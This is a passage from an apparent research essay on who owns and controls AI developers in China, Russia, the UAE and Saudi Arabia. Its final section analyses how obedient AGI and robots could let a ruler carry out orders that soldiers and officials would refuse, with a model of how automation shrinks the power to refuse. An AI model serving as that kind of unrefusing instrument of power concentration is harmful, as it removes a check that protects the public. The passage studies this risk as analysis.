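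Taihong paid a quarter of the price per share that the British bank HSBC had paid two months earlier. At HSBC's price the shares would have cost about $260 million, so the state sellers may have given up nearly $200 million, though HSBC was buying a larger stake, for which investors sometimes pay extra. By 2007 Taihong's Ping An shares were worth $3.7 billion, and the relatives' part was worth up to $2.2 billion. Barboza found no evidence that Wen had intervened in the decision about Ping An or knew of the shares.

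In a statement translated in the South China Morning Post's *Statement from lawyers of Premier Wen Jiabao's family*, lawyers hired by Wen's family denied that the "hidden riches" existed and wrote that the relatives held no shares in any company. They also wrote that Wen's mother had never had any income beyond her salary and pension, according to the newspaper's report *Wen Jiabao's family says claims of hidden fortune are 'lies'*.

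Duan Weihong, the businesswoman who ran Taihong, told Barboza that the Ping An shares were all hers. She said she had borrowed other people's names to conceal how many she owned, and that it was an accident that those people were the premier's relatives. Her former husband, Desmond Shum, later contradicted her in his memoir *Red Roulette* (2021), writing that Wen's wife was a silent partner and that Duan took the blame to protect her. A share register would look the same whether the relatives were fronts for Duan or she was a front for them, so it cannot show which account is true. But Duan was a close friend of Wen's wife, so an accident seems unlikely.

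Bloomberg published a similar investigation of Xi's relatives in June 2012, a few months before he became Party leader, which HeraldNet reprinted as *Family of Chinese leader Xi rakes in millions* (2012). Most of the assets it traced belonged to Xi's older sister, Qi Qiaoqiao, her husband Deng, and her daughter. They included investments in companies with total assets of $376 million and an indirect 18 percent stake in a rare-earths company with assets of $1.73 billion. The daughter had also invested 3.17 million yuan in an electronics maker before its 2010 listing, and her stake had since grown to $20.2 million. The company's founder had been a business-school classmate of Qi's.

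These figures do not subtract debts, so they overstate the family's wealth. Bloomberg traced no assets to Xi, his wife or his daughter, and found no sign that he had helped his relatives. His family did not respond publicly, according to The Peninsula. The government blocked the websites of both news organisations.

The investigations are strong evidence of what the relatives owned but weak evidence that the leaders helped them. The leaders may not have needed to help. Roderick MacFarquhar, a historian of Chinese politics, told Bloomberg that people treat a leader's sibling well to gain favour with the leader. A relative can therefore get a very good deal before any official has done anything in return.

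### Cheap land

A statistical study of land sales gives a better idea of how common such favours were. Local governments are the only sellers of urban land in China. In *Busting the “Princelings”*, Chen and Kung (2019) examined more than a million of their sales between 2004 and 2016. Firms with ties to princelings (relatives of leading Party figures, in this case Politburo members) paid 55.4 to 59.9 percent less than buyers without such ties.

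The study compares each connected firm's plots with others that the same city sold in the same year for the same use. It also adjusts for the land's quality and size, the method of sale and whether the buyer was a state enterprise. The strictest version uses only plots within 500 metres of one that a connected firm bought, to rule out that these firms simply chose worse neighbourhoods.

The data contained serious errors. Manso (2025), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, found that nearly a third of the rows were exact copies of other rows, as were about half of the rows for connected firms. Some were separate sales of identical plots, but many recorded the same sale more than once. The discount remained when Manso removed all the copies. In the 500-metre comparison, a political tie lowered the logarithm of the price by 0.804, a discount of 1 − e<sup>−0.804</sup>, or about 55 percent. If an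 ordinary buyer paid 1,000 yuan per square metre, a connected firm would have paid about 450 for similar land nearby.

Firms with closer ties to power received larger discounts. Manso estimates that firms with ties to the Politburo Standing Committee paid about 64 percent less than ordinary buyers, while firms with ties to other Politburo members paid about 44 percent less. The discount did not shrink significantly after the connected official retired. Either local officials were not just rewarding people who could help them at that moment, or they expected retired leaders to keep their influence.

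Chen and Kung found that provincial Party secretaries who gave the discounts were 23.4 percent more likely to be promoted to national leadership. This would explain why they sold public land so cheaply, but Manso could not recheck the result because the published data do not link sales to individual officials. Private companies could also reward officials. *Trading Favours through the Revolving Door* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that officials who had sold land cheaply to listed companies later received seats on those companies' boards.

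### Private owners with state partners

A company can also have official connections without enriching any official's family. In the late 1990s the carmaker Chery could not get a licence because planners wanted a few large state-owned companies to make the country's cars. Chery sold 20 percent of its shares to one of them, Shanghai Automobile. This legally made Chery a subsidiary, and it got its licence. Shanghai Automobile later sold the shares back.

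*Special Deals from Special Investors* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) used registration records for every Chinese company to count partnerships between private owners and the state. It classed a private owner as directly connected if the owner and a state enterprise each held at least 10 percent of the same company. The number of such owners rose from about 45,000 in 2000 to 130,000 in 2019. Over the same period, the share of China's registered capital held by these owners and by those with a connected private partner rose from 14.1 to 33.5 percent. Of the 26 private owners among the country's 100 largest owners, 18 had direct ties to the state and another four had indirect ones.

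After gaining a state partner, private owners expanded faster and into more provinces and industries. But they were already growing quickly, so state enterprises may have chosen successful partners as well as helped them. The records do not show who kept the gains. Bai and colleagues point out that a state investor could take more from its private partner than it contributes.

The study covers ties to state enterprises but not to leaders' families, so it does not measure elite capture. Liang Wenfeng would not count as directly connected through DeepSeek, because no state investor holds close to 10 percent of it. But the Chery case suggests that state investors might help him get the electricity, chips and permission to release models that AI developers need.

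### Partners who can ruin each other

Meg Rithmire, a political scientist at Harvard Business School, explains why many entrepreneurs who want official help prefer corrupt partnerships to legal ones like Chery's. Her 2023 book compares China with Malaysia and with Indonesia under Suharto. *Precarious Ties*, Georgetown University's summary of a talk about the book, describes two kinds of relationship between business and authoritarian rulers. In mutual alignment, the regime arranges its institutions so that capitalists do well by investing in growth. In mutual endangerment, business and political elites are entangled in corrupt deals, and each side can ruin the other.

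Rithmire argues that China has come to resemble Indonesia, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Entrepreneurs and officials distrust each other and take part in illegal dealings together to guarantee their safety.

Suppose an official could make 10 million yuan by letting a rival seize an entrepreneur's company, and no court would stop him. But the entrepreneur has already put shares in the name of the official's brother, and would probably reveal this if he lost the company. If the official has a one-in-four chance of losing his career and fortune as a result, together worth 60 million yuan, he would expect to lose 15 million by betraying the entrepreneur, so he leaves the company alone. The entrepreneur keeps quiet because he paid the bribe and exposure would endanger him too.

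This protection lasts only as long as both sides have something to lose. If investigators are about to arrest the official, he may name the entrepreneur, hoping for a lighter sentence. Partners who expect the arrangement to collapse also have reason to quickly move money out of the business and abroad, which makes mutual endangerment worse for the economy than a stable system of bribes.

*The Emergence of Mafia-like Business Systems in China* (Rithmire and Chen, 2021) describes large private groups that grew in this way. It compares them to a mafia because they rely on plunder and concealment and manipulate the financial system. Ties to powerful families did not protect such tycoons. Anbang's chairman, Wu Xiaohui, was imprisoned even though he had married a granddaughter of Deng Xiaoping. Xiao Jianhua, a financier whose company bought a stake from Xi's sister and brother-in-law, disappeared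 from a Hong Kong hotel in 2017 and was later sentenced to 13 years in prison. Duan Weihong vanished in Beijing the same year.

### What the anti-corruption campaign changed

Xi began an anti-corruption campaign when he took power in late 2012. By 2022 investigators had found 4.7 million officials guilty, according to *Wealth and Corrupt Activities of the Leadership of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), a report by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Because that number depends on how hard the Party looked for corruption, it doesn't show whether capture declined.

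The land data are more useful. The table gives the discounts that follow from Manso's estimates for plots within 500 metres of each other.

| Change | Discount without it | Discount with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale after 2012 | 60% | 46% |
| Central inspection of the province | 56% | 14% |
| Provincial Party secretary appointed under Xi | 59% | 27% |

The three rows overlap, since the inspections and appointments all came after 2012. Inspections before 2012 had made no measurable difference, so it probably mattered that officials now believed they might be punished. The evidence on how much land connected firms bought is less clear, because their advantage in quantity began to shrink in 2011, before the campaign, and Manso found no significant overall change after 2012 when the duplicate rows were excluded.

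Some of the gains went to state enterprises. Fang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Anti-Corruption Campaign and the Resurgence of the SOEs in China* that, once the campaign began, even an honest official risked looking corrupt if he sold land to a private developer. Selling to a state enterprise was safer, and state enterprises' share of residential land purchases rose after the campaign started.

It is harder to tell whether the campaign also shifted gains to people close to Xi. His relatives seem to have given up a good deal. Between 2012 and 2014, Qi and Deng sold or closed their investments in at least ten companies, according to New York Times findings in the Taipei Times (2014). They had also bought shares in the property company Wanda for $28.6 million in 2009. The Taipei Times (2015) reported that this stake would have been worth $201 million by 2015, but Wanda's chairman said Qi and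 Deng had sold it cheaply two months before the company listed, according to NDTV.

But the family did not sell everything. Qi and Deng's main holding company kept three assets worth at least $234 million. In October 2013 the company passed to a longtime business associate, who may have bought it or may be holding it as a nominee. ODNI found that Xi's family still had millions in investments in 2024. It said relatives might be managing these for Xi, but it had no data linking the investments to him.

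ODNI also reported that the campaign's early targets included officials with ties to Xi's predecessors, but that academic studies of its first ten years found no focus on particular factions. Being close to Xi did not protect officials either, as the purge of his own generals shows. ODNI's account is more credible because an American intelligence office has little reason to flatter Xi.

The campaign therefore probably reduced capture in land, and there is no good evidence that it redirected the gains to Xi's circle. But the evidence is thin, because the land data end in 2016 and officials restricted access to records after the 2012 investigations. Manso's results also do not separate firms with ties to Xi's allies from other connected firms, so they cannot show whether the two groups paid different prices.

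### Connected shareholders in AI

WireScreen's study of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun names no relative of a current or former leader among their shareholders. Its records could easily miss one, because they do not cover most offshore parent companies and cannot identify nominees who hold shares for someone else.

DeepSeek's second funding round, which came after the study, did include an investor with a known family connection. Boyu Capital holds just under 0.6 percent of DeepSeek, worth about 3.6 billion yuan at the round's valuation. Reuters reported in 2014 that Alvin Jiang, a grandson of former president Jiang Zemin, co-founded Boyu. Boyu also bought into Alibaba in 2012, two years before Alibaba listed in New York.

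Boyu's stake is not evidence of elite capture. Private-equity firms mostly invest other people's money, so Jiang's personal interest, if he has one, could be small. Like China Mobile, Boyu accepted a structure that gave it no votes, and there is no report that it paid less than other investors. Its political connection is to the family of a leader who died in 2022, not to Xi's circle.

If Boyu's connections helped at all, they probably helped it get into the round. Places were scarce, and early investors did well. The national AI fund's first stake cost about 980 million yuan in June 2026 and was worth about 1.4 billion at October's valuation. A place in such a round can be a valuable favour even if the investor pays full price.

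Capture is also likely in state funds because their managers invest public money at their own discretion. A private manager typically keeps about a fifth of a fund's profits, and an official's relative could receive some of that money by owning part of the management company. The relative could also invest alongside the fund through a separate partnership. In July 2022 the anti-corruption authorities began investigating the general manager of the Big Fund and a former head of the company that managed the Big Fund's investments. The Big Fund later became the AI fund's main backer. Nobody has reported similar problems at the AI fund, but they would be hard to detect because the fund is secretive about its investments.

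DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai should reveal more about its shareholders. Under rules from February 2021, a company that applies to list in mainland China must identify anyone who bought shares in the previous twelve months, explain the price and end any nominee arrangements. But when shareholders are owned through layers of other entities, the company's advisers have to trace the final owners mainly if the price looks abnormal. A leader's relative who bought at the normal price through an ordinary fund might never appear in the prospectus, even though the shares would be worth far more than the relative paid if the company went on to build AGI.

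## Who controls technology companies in Russia and the Gulf monarchies

Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are autocracies with their own AI companies, though none of these companies makes a model that competes with the best Chinese ones. Friends or relatives of the ruler openly run or chair several of them, so it is easier than in China to see who gains from combining political power and technology.

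### Four kinds of autocracy

Researchers commonly sort autocracies by the group that picks leaders and shapes policy. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) introduced the standard data set, which covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. A regime in the data means one group's period of rule, so Iran counts once under the shah and again under the clerics. Most regimes belong to one of four types, and each type suggests a different pattern of ownership.

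- In a party regime, a party organisation controls appointments and policy, and leaders rise through it. One would expect the state to own the largest companies and the party to choose their managers, who give up control when they leave the post.
- In a personalist regime, valuable companies should go to people the leader trusts, often as private property that he can take back.
- In a military regime, a group of officers rules. Companies tend to end up with the armed forces, as in Myanmar, where two army conglomerates have owned banks, breweries and mines.
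- In a monarchy, a family holds the highest office by right of birth. Its members are likely to own or chair leading companies while also holding government posts.

The data set classes China as a party regime, Russia since 1993 as personalist, and the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as monarchies. A regime keeps the same label for as long as it lasts, so the labels don't distinguish between China under Mao, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by the same three researchers, adds a yearly score for personalism based on eight signs, such as whether the leader controls the security services. A party regime can become much more personalist on such a scale and still be a party regime, and Xi's purges suggest that China has done so.

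### Do legislatures protect owners?

A legislature might make it harder for an autocrat to seize companies, because businesspeople and regional leaders could use it to anticipate a seizure and bargain over it. Wright (2008), in *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?*, argued that rulers who need domestic investment create legislatures that bind them, since investors would otherwise hold back. Rulers who rely on oil or mineral revenue need investors' trust less and use their legislatures to bribe and divide opponents. In his data, binding legislatures were associated with faster growth and more investment.

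In *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk*, Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth (2014) objected that nobody had shown authoritarian legislatures restraining a leader or reversing his actions. They found that stronger legislatures were associated with better rules against cheating by company insiders, but not with a lower risk of seizure by the state.

Part of the disagreement may come from lumping different autocracies together. Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, used data on oil nationalisations in a sample of autocracies and separated personalist regimes from the rest. In simplified form, their comparison is

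risk = *a* + *b* × *L* + *c* × *P* + *d* × (*L* × *P*),

where *L* is 1 if the country has a legislature and *P* is 1 if the regime is personalist (each is otherwise 0). A legislature changes the risk by *b* in a non-personalist regime and by *b* + *d* in a personalist one. They found that the first effect was negative and the second positive.

Suppose the risk of nationalisation over some period is 10 percent in any autocracy without a legislature, and that having a legislature changes it to 5 percent in a party regime and 15 percent in a personalist regime. A study that pooled equal numbers of both regime types would find no effect, although legislatures halved the risk in party regimes and raised it by half in personalist ones.

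The risk may be higher because members of a personalist ruler's legislature owe him their seats, so they cannot refuse him and can pass the laws that make a seizure legal. The finding is only a correlation, since rulers decide whether to have a legislature, and it is based entirely on the oil industry. Russia is in the riskier group because it has a parliament and a personalist regime, and its best-known seizure was of an oil company.

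### How Yukos became part of Rosneft

In 2003 Yukos pumped about a fifth of Russia's oil. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was Russia's richest man and gave money to opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, and the tax authorities made claims against Yukos that eventually reached about $28 billion. To collect, the government auctioned 76.79 percent of Yuganskneftegaz, Yukos's main production business, on 19 December 2004.

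The winner, Baikalfinansgrup, was thirteen days old. It had share capital of 10,000 roubles ($358), and its address was a building with a vodka bar in the town of Tver. It bid 261 billion roubles ($9.3 billion), between 37 and 49 percent of the market value that investment banks had estimated. A company from the Gazprom group also attended the auction but did not bid. Four days later the state oil company Rosneft bought Baikalfinansgrup, and with it the oil fields. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft bought most of what was left.

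The state gained the asset because it owned all of Rosneft at the time, but control went to an insider, Igor Sechin. He was a deputy head of Putin's staff who had become Rosneft's chairman a few months before the auction, and he is now its chief executive. The case was formal nationalisation, but for two decades Sechin, one of Putin's closest associates, has had more say over the oil fields than any ministry.

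### Sberbank and VK

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, makes the GigaChat family of AI models. The finance ministry has owned 50 percent plus one share since 2020, when it bought the stake from the central bank, and private investors own the rest. Herman Gref, who was Putin's economy minister, has run the bank since 2007. Sberbank paid 787 billion roubles in dividends for 2024, so the state received about 393 billion. The treasury profits more clearly from Sberbank than from any other Russian company that matters for AI.

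VK owns Russia's largest social network. The Moscow Times (2022) calls it government-controlled, while the business outlet The Bell reports that groups linked to Yury Kovalchuk, a banker and friend of Putin, hold a large stake. Both descriptions have some basis. In December 2021 the insurer Sogaz, which has ties to Kovalchuk, bought into a holding company that had 57.3 percent of VK's votes but about 5 percent of its capital. Sogaz and Gazprom-Media each owned 45 percent of the holding company, and the state arms conglomerate Rostec owned 10 percent.

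The same month, Vladimir Kiriyenko became VK's chief executive. His father, Sergei Kiriyenko, oversees domestic politics in Putin's administration. VK lost about 95 billion roubles in 2024, so its owners are very unlikely to have held it for the dividends. They control a channel to most of the Russian public, and in 2025 the government made phone sellers preinstall Max, a messaging app that VK had developed. Control of VK gave the Kremlin influence over what Russians read and write, and it put a small group of insiders in a position to use that influence.

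### Yandex: from golden share to forced sale

Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine and the country's most popular AI service, Alice AI. Until 2024 its parent was a Dutch company listed on an American exchange, and founder Arkady Volozh's family trust held 45.1 percent of the votes, according to Russia.Post. Sberbank held a golden share in it from 2009.

In 2019 Russia's presidential administration backed a plan to limit foreign ownership of important technology companies, and Yandex negotiated an alternative. Sberbank agreed to sell its golden share in Yandex for €1 (bne IntelliNews, 2019, *Russia's Sberbank accepts Yandex restructuring, to sell golden share for €1*). The share went to a new "public interest foundation" with a board of 11 Russian citizens (RFE/RL). The foundation had no claim on profits. But it could stop anyone from building up a stake of more than 10 percent in Yandex,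 appoint two of the company's directors, and veto deals that involved intellectual property, users' data or foreign governments (The Moscow Times).

The political analyst Tatiana Stanovaya (2019) called the arrangement fragile in *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile*. It lasted until the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The foundation could block unwanted foreign buyers, but the problem now was that the foreign owners wanted to leave and Volozh, who lived in Israel, opposed the war. Andrey Kostin, the head of the state bank VTB, proposed putting Yandex under external management, which Russia.Post describes as effectively nationalisation.

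The Kremlin did not take up Kostin's idea. In November 2022, according to officially unconfirmed press reports, Putin met the former finance minister Alexei Kudrin and agreed to divide the company, with Volozh keeping some of the foreign businesses (The Bell). By May 2023 Putin had approved a list of buyers that included the metals magnate Vladimir Potanin, according to sources cited by The Moscow Times (2023).

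In February 2024, Yandex named the buyers of its Russian business. Managers would own 35 percent of the purchasing fund, the venture investor Alexander Chachava 25 percent, a subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil 15 percent, the executive Pavel Prass 15 percent, and Alexander Ryazanov, formerly of Gazprom, 10 percent. The Bell's *Yandex gets a new set of owners* puts the price at 475 billion roubles ($5.2 billion), after a 50 percent discount that the government required of all departing foreign owners. The sale closed on 15 July 2024, ending foreign ownership of the business (Reuters, 2024).

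The discount gave the buyers a paper gain about equal to the price they paid. That price was nine times Yandex's 2023 adjusted profit of 52.1 billion roubles. By 2025 adjusted profit had grown to 141.4 billion, according to Yandex's *Annual Report — 2025* (2026), so the price was less than three and a half times that year's profit.

It is harder to say who the buyers really were. The Bell writes that there is little doubt that they were a front for others, including Kovalchuk, but its evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Two sources believed that some of the buyers were intermediaries, Prass was a longtime associate of Kovalchuk, and Chachava had invested alongside Vladimir Kiriyenko. The buyers' obscurity also has an innocent explanation. Yandex's foreign directors and shareholders could not legally approve a sale to anyone under Western sanctions, which ruled out most of Russia's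 famous billionaires.

Later events support part of the suspicion. The purchasing fund did not have to disclose its ultimate owners, and The Bell warned that others could quietly replace the named buyers once a one-year ban on selling ended. The first stage of the deal closed in May 2024. Interfax (2025) reported in *T-Technologies, Interros entity now owns member of consortium that bought Yandex* that a company belonging to the bank group T-Technologies and Potanin's Interros took over Ryazanov's share on 26 May 2025. Potanin, who was on the list reported in 2023, therefore gained a stake through a company two years later. No such record links Kovalchuk to Yandex's shares.

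The managers' 35 percent share of the fund amounted to 22.6 percent of Yandex at the end of 2024, when the fund owned 64.58 percent of the company (0.35 × 64.58). When the fund distributed the shares in July 2025, the managers received 16.3 percent of the company, according to Yandex (2025). Some of the difference may have gone to the staff incentive programme, which held 3.62 percent. The managers kept their special shareholder rights and still ran the business.

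That summer Alexander Kalin, a former head of a brokerage, acquired a stake with 6.8 percent of the votes and 6.51 percent of the capital. He gave it up in November 2026, according to *У 6,51% уставного капитала «Яндекса» сменился владелец* (Vedomosti, 2026). *Новый акционер «Яндекса» не продержался и двух лет* (CNews, 2026) names the new holders as Olga Bulantseva and Andrei Mordavchenkov. Each owns 26 percent of a company that holds the stake through three further layers of companies. Yandex paid about 60.5 billion roubles in dividends in 2025, and 6.51 percent of that is nearly 4 billion. A Russian with good access to corporate filings can learn these two names, but not why these people own so much of the country's leading AI company.

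Chachava, the largest individual shareholder, had meanwhile raised his stake to as much as 19.69 percent. The European Union sanctioned him on 16 November 2026, and he left the board the same day (Kommersant, 2026). CNews reports that one of the EU's reasons was that Yandex brings the Russian government considerable profit. The state is not among the large shareholders that Yandex has named, so the EU presumably meant taxes.

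Insiders and politically acceptable investors therefore gained most from the sale, at the expense of the foreign shareholders. Putin got owners with no reason to defy him, but the state gained nothing as a shareholder. Volozh did better than anyone expected because he built Nebius, an AI infrastructure company, from the foreign businesses left after the sale. Nebius more than tripled in value in the year to July 2026 and is 9.3 percent owned by Nvidia (Lenta.ru, 2026).

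### The seizures since 2022

Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russian prosecutors have sued to seize hundreds of private companies, usually by arguing that a privatisation in the 1990s was illegal or that an owner was corrupt or lived abroad. Putin has also put foreign companies under temporary state management by decree. He did this to the Russian business of the French dairy company Danone in July 2023, and a nephew of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, became its chief executive.

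That appointment was not unusual. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Members of Putin’s inner circle routinely handed control* (2026) examined the 50 largest nationalised companies that the federal property agency was waiting to sell. Structures associated with Arkady Rotenberg, a childhood friend of Putin, controlled at least 11, and three more had chief executives from other Rotenberg companies. People linked to Dmitry Patrushev, the son of a former security chief, headed another ten. Former managers from two other Putin-linked billionaires' companies ran three more, bringing the total controlled or run by these groups to at least 27.

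The state legally owns all these companies, but it owns many of them only temporarily, between one private owner and the next. Whoever manages a company before its sale knows its accounts and can influence its price, so he is well placed to buy it or help a friend buy it. The investigation covers only companies still awaiting sale, few of them technology firms, and does not show how much money the managers took. But it is good evidence of whom the Kremlin trusts with seized property.

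### G42, MGX and Humain

The Gulf monarchies have used oil money to invest in AI. G42, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018, builds data centres and AI systems. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the Emirates and a brother of the president. G42 is a private company and does not publish a full list of its shareholders. Its known shareholders include Mubadala, a state investment fund, and Microsoft, which bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024 and received a board seat.

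MGX is an investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in March 2024. Tahnoon also chairs MGX and the government council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and in January 2026 it took 15 percent of the new company that runs TikTok in the United States. The next month it helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic.

Humain, launched in May 2025, is Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, founded it and at first owned all of it. In October 2025 the state oil company Aramco agreed in outline to take a significant minority stake, with PIF keeping the majority. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both Humain and PIF. In February 2026 Humain invested $3 billion in xAI.

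None of the three companies had to be nationalised, because the ruling families were involved from the start. None has a founder like Volozh or Liang Wenfeng, who built a company first and then had to deal with the state. Their chief executives are hired managers whom a prince can replace.

### Where the state ends and the family begins

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both distinguish in law between public property and the ruler's own. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of 1992 makes oil the property of the state, and the Emirati constitution makes natural resources the public property of each emirate. But the ruling families decide what the state does with this property. In Saudi Arabia, the Basic Law reserves the throne for descendants of the kingdom's founder, the king appoints the ministers, and no elected parliament approves the budget or inspects PIF's accounts.

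Tahnoon, the hardest case, became chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign funds, in 2023. He also chairs International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate majority-owned by Royal Group, his private business group. When a state fund invests alongside one of his companies, he may be both a trustee of the public money and a private owner, and outsiders cannot tell which side got better terms.

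In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The parties signed the deal in January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration. In the months after the deal, MGX, which invests largely public money, used World Liberty's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion stake in the exchange Binance, and the US government agreed to let the Emirates buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and nothing proves that one deal was made in exchange for another. But Tahnoon's private purchase may have helped his country, his AI company and himself at once, and no existing record would separate the three benefits.

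In Saudi Arabia, ownership is clearer and control is more personal. PIF is a state body, and Humain's profits should go to it. The king's relatives once restrained him, and senior princes deposed King Saud in 1964. Michael Herb's *All in the Family* (1999) argues that Gulf dynasties survive because relatives who share out the ministries can hold each other in check. Mohammed bin Salman broke with that system. He replaced a cousin as heir in June 2017, and that November the authorities detained princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel until most agreed to hand over assets, which the attorney general valued at more than 400 billion riyals ($107 billion) in total. Abu Dhabi is closer to Herb's model because its ruling brothers still divide the main funds and ministries among themselves.

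The United States also constrains the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because it can withhold future shipments of advanced chips. G42 had to remove Chinese equipment before its deal with Microsoft. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 and Humain, under security conditions.

### The cases beside China

The table compares seven companies. The person with the last word is the one who would probably prevail in a serious dispute, not the one who makes everyday decisions.

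| Company | Legal owner | Person with the last word | Who profits | What limits the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng, about 67%; private and state investors | Liang in business matters; Xi if he chose to intervene | Liang and the investors | Need for private talent and investment; the Party's organisation, though weakly |
| Sberbank (Russia) | Finance ministry, 50% plus one share; private investors | Putin | The treasury and private shareholders | Need for a solvent bank |
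| Yandex (Russia) | Managers, Chachava and other private investors | Putin | The same owners, and possibly others behind them | Need for skilled staff, who can emigrate |
| VK (Russia) | State-linked companies and private investors | Putin | Few so far, because of losses | Users' willingness to use its services |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Undisclosed mix of royal, state and foreign investors | Tahnoon, or his brother the president | The same investors | Senior relatives; American control of chips |
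| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Mubadala and G42 as founders | Tahnoon, or his brother the president | State funds and G42's owners | Senior relatives; American control of chips |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | PIF, with a minority planned for Aramco | Mohammed bin Salman | The state, through PIF | American control of chips; oil income |

The second and third columns differ in nearly every row. Formal ownership ranges from majority state-owned to private, but in each country one man or one pair of brothers could settle a serious dispute.

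### How well the comparison carries over

The most obvious difference between these states and China is where government revenue comes from. Oil supplied about 60 percent of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024. In Russia, oil and gas supplied about 30 percent of federal revenue that year and less than a quarter in 2025, so Russia depends on them less than its reputation suggests. China has no comparable resource income. Its officials credit private companies with more than half of tax revenue and about 60 percent of output, so China's leaders have more to lose by frightening investors.

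For this reason, we would expect China to have a binding legislature under Wright's theory, but the National People's Congress does not constrain the country's leaders. It voted almost unanimously to let Xi stay on as president. Chinese leaders show restraint towards companies when they judge that it serves their own interests. They ended the technology crackdown in 2022 because growth was suffering, but a company that promised to replace much of the private economy would change that judgement.

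China's ruling party matters more than the country's lack of oil. Sechin has been at Rosneft for more than two decades, while the Party can remove the heads of China's state companies at any time and regularly moves them to other posts. In April 2011 its personnel department sent the head of the oil company CNOOC to run its rival Sinopec, whose own chief became governor of Fujian. An official who expects to move in a few years finds it hard to gain personal control of a company. If the Party took over an AI developer, it would most likely put a career official or the existing founder in charge. A childhood friend of the leader would be a surprising choice.

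This protection depends on the Party's system holding up when the leader wants to get round it. Wilson and Wright's results have opposite implications for China depending on whether it is classed as a party regime or as one that Xi has made personalist, and their oil data cannot settle which it is. Xi's purges have so far replaced people without giving their companies to his friends, which sets China apart from Russia.

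China has more competing companies than Russia or the Gulf states. Yandex had no domestic search rival of its size, and each Gulf state has built one national champion. China has at least half a dozen serious AI developers, and the Party could hardly replace all their founders with trusted insiders. The Yandex sale also depended on a war, an absent founder and foreign shareholders who had to accept half price. By contrast, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, lives in Hangzhou, and the company's known investors are almost all Chinese.

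The Kremlin could have nationalised Yandex, but it got what it wanted by choosing who could buy the company. Beijing could do the same with DeepSeek by having Liang transfer his voting partnerships to someone it trusted, and the company register would still list DeepSeek as private. This method works wherever courts will not protect an owner, whether or not the country has oil.

Insiders also gain most when a company changes hands. Yuganskneftegaz sold for less than half its estimated value and Yandex for half its market price. Chinese firms with ties to Politburo families got land at a similar discount. In a forced sale of an AI developer, the price and the list of permitted buyers would be a better guide to elite capture than the new owner's official status.

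Yandex's 2019 foundation was a detailed, legally valid compromise that was acceptable to the Kremlin, but it was obsolete within three years because the Kremlin's needs had changed. A negotiated structure meant to protect a Chinese laboratory, whether a golden share with limited powers or a partnership like Liang's, could fail for the same reason.

The Gulf pattern, in which princes openly chair AI companies, is the least likely to spread to China. Princes can do this because the law gives their families the right to rule. Relatives of Chinese leaders have no such right, and those who grew rich mostly did so through nominees and obscure holding companies. If a leader's son headed a Chinese AI laboratory, it would be a sign that the Party no longer controlled appointments.

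## How AGI could change what rulers need from other people

A ruler's orders take effect only if other people carry them out. Soldiers have to fire, clerks have to file the arrest papers, and other people have to earn the money that pays them, but any of these people can refuse.

One officer's refusal to use force rarely matters, but wider refusals can bring down a government. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army based near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His soldiers entered the capital under other officers, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. In Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit and several army commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day.

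### How AGI could weaken the power to refuse

AGI and robots could together do the work of the people a ruler relies on. If these systems obeyed whoever controlled them, the ruler could give them orders that humans would refuse. If he also deployed them before the people they replaced could organise, and nobody else had systems as good, he would need far fewer supporters, or in the terms of selectorate theory, a smaller winning coalition.

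The premise about work is most plausible for office jobs, such as surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio China would need nearly 8 million. AGI could read messages and listen to calls with a tiny fraction of that staff. Breaking up a crowd is harder to automate because it requires machines that can move among people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots, and so would no longer need human supporters to put down an uprising.

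Partial automation would already make refusal harder. Suppose a force can do *N* units of work when everyone obeys, an operation needs *K* units, and machines supply *M* of the total. The humans can stop the operation only if the share of them who refuse is greater than

(*N* − *K*) / (*N* − *M*).

Suppose an operation needs 800 members of a force of 1,000. Without machines, it fails if more than a fifth of the force refuses. If machines replace 700 people, it fails only if more than two-thirds of the remaining 300 refuse. If machines replace 800, it can go ahead even if everyone left refuses.

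The formula unrealistically treats everyone as interchangeable. A dozen technicians who maintain the machines might be able to stop all of them. Automation would therefore take bargaining power from thousands of ordinary soldiers and officials and give some of it to a few specialists, whom a ruler could pay generously and watch closely.

### AI-enabled coups

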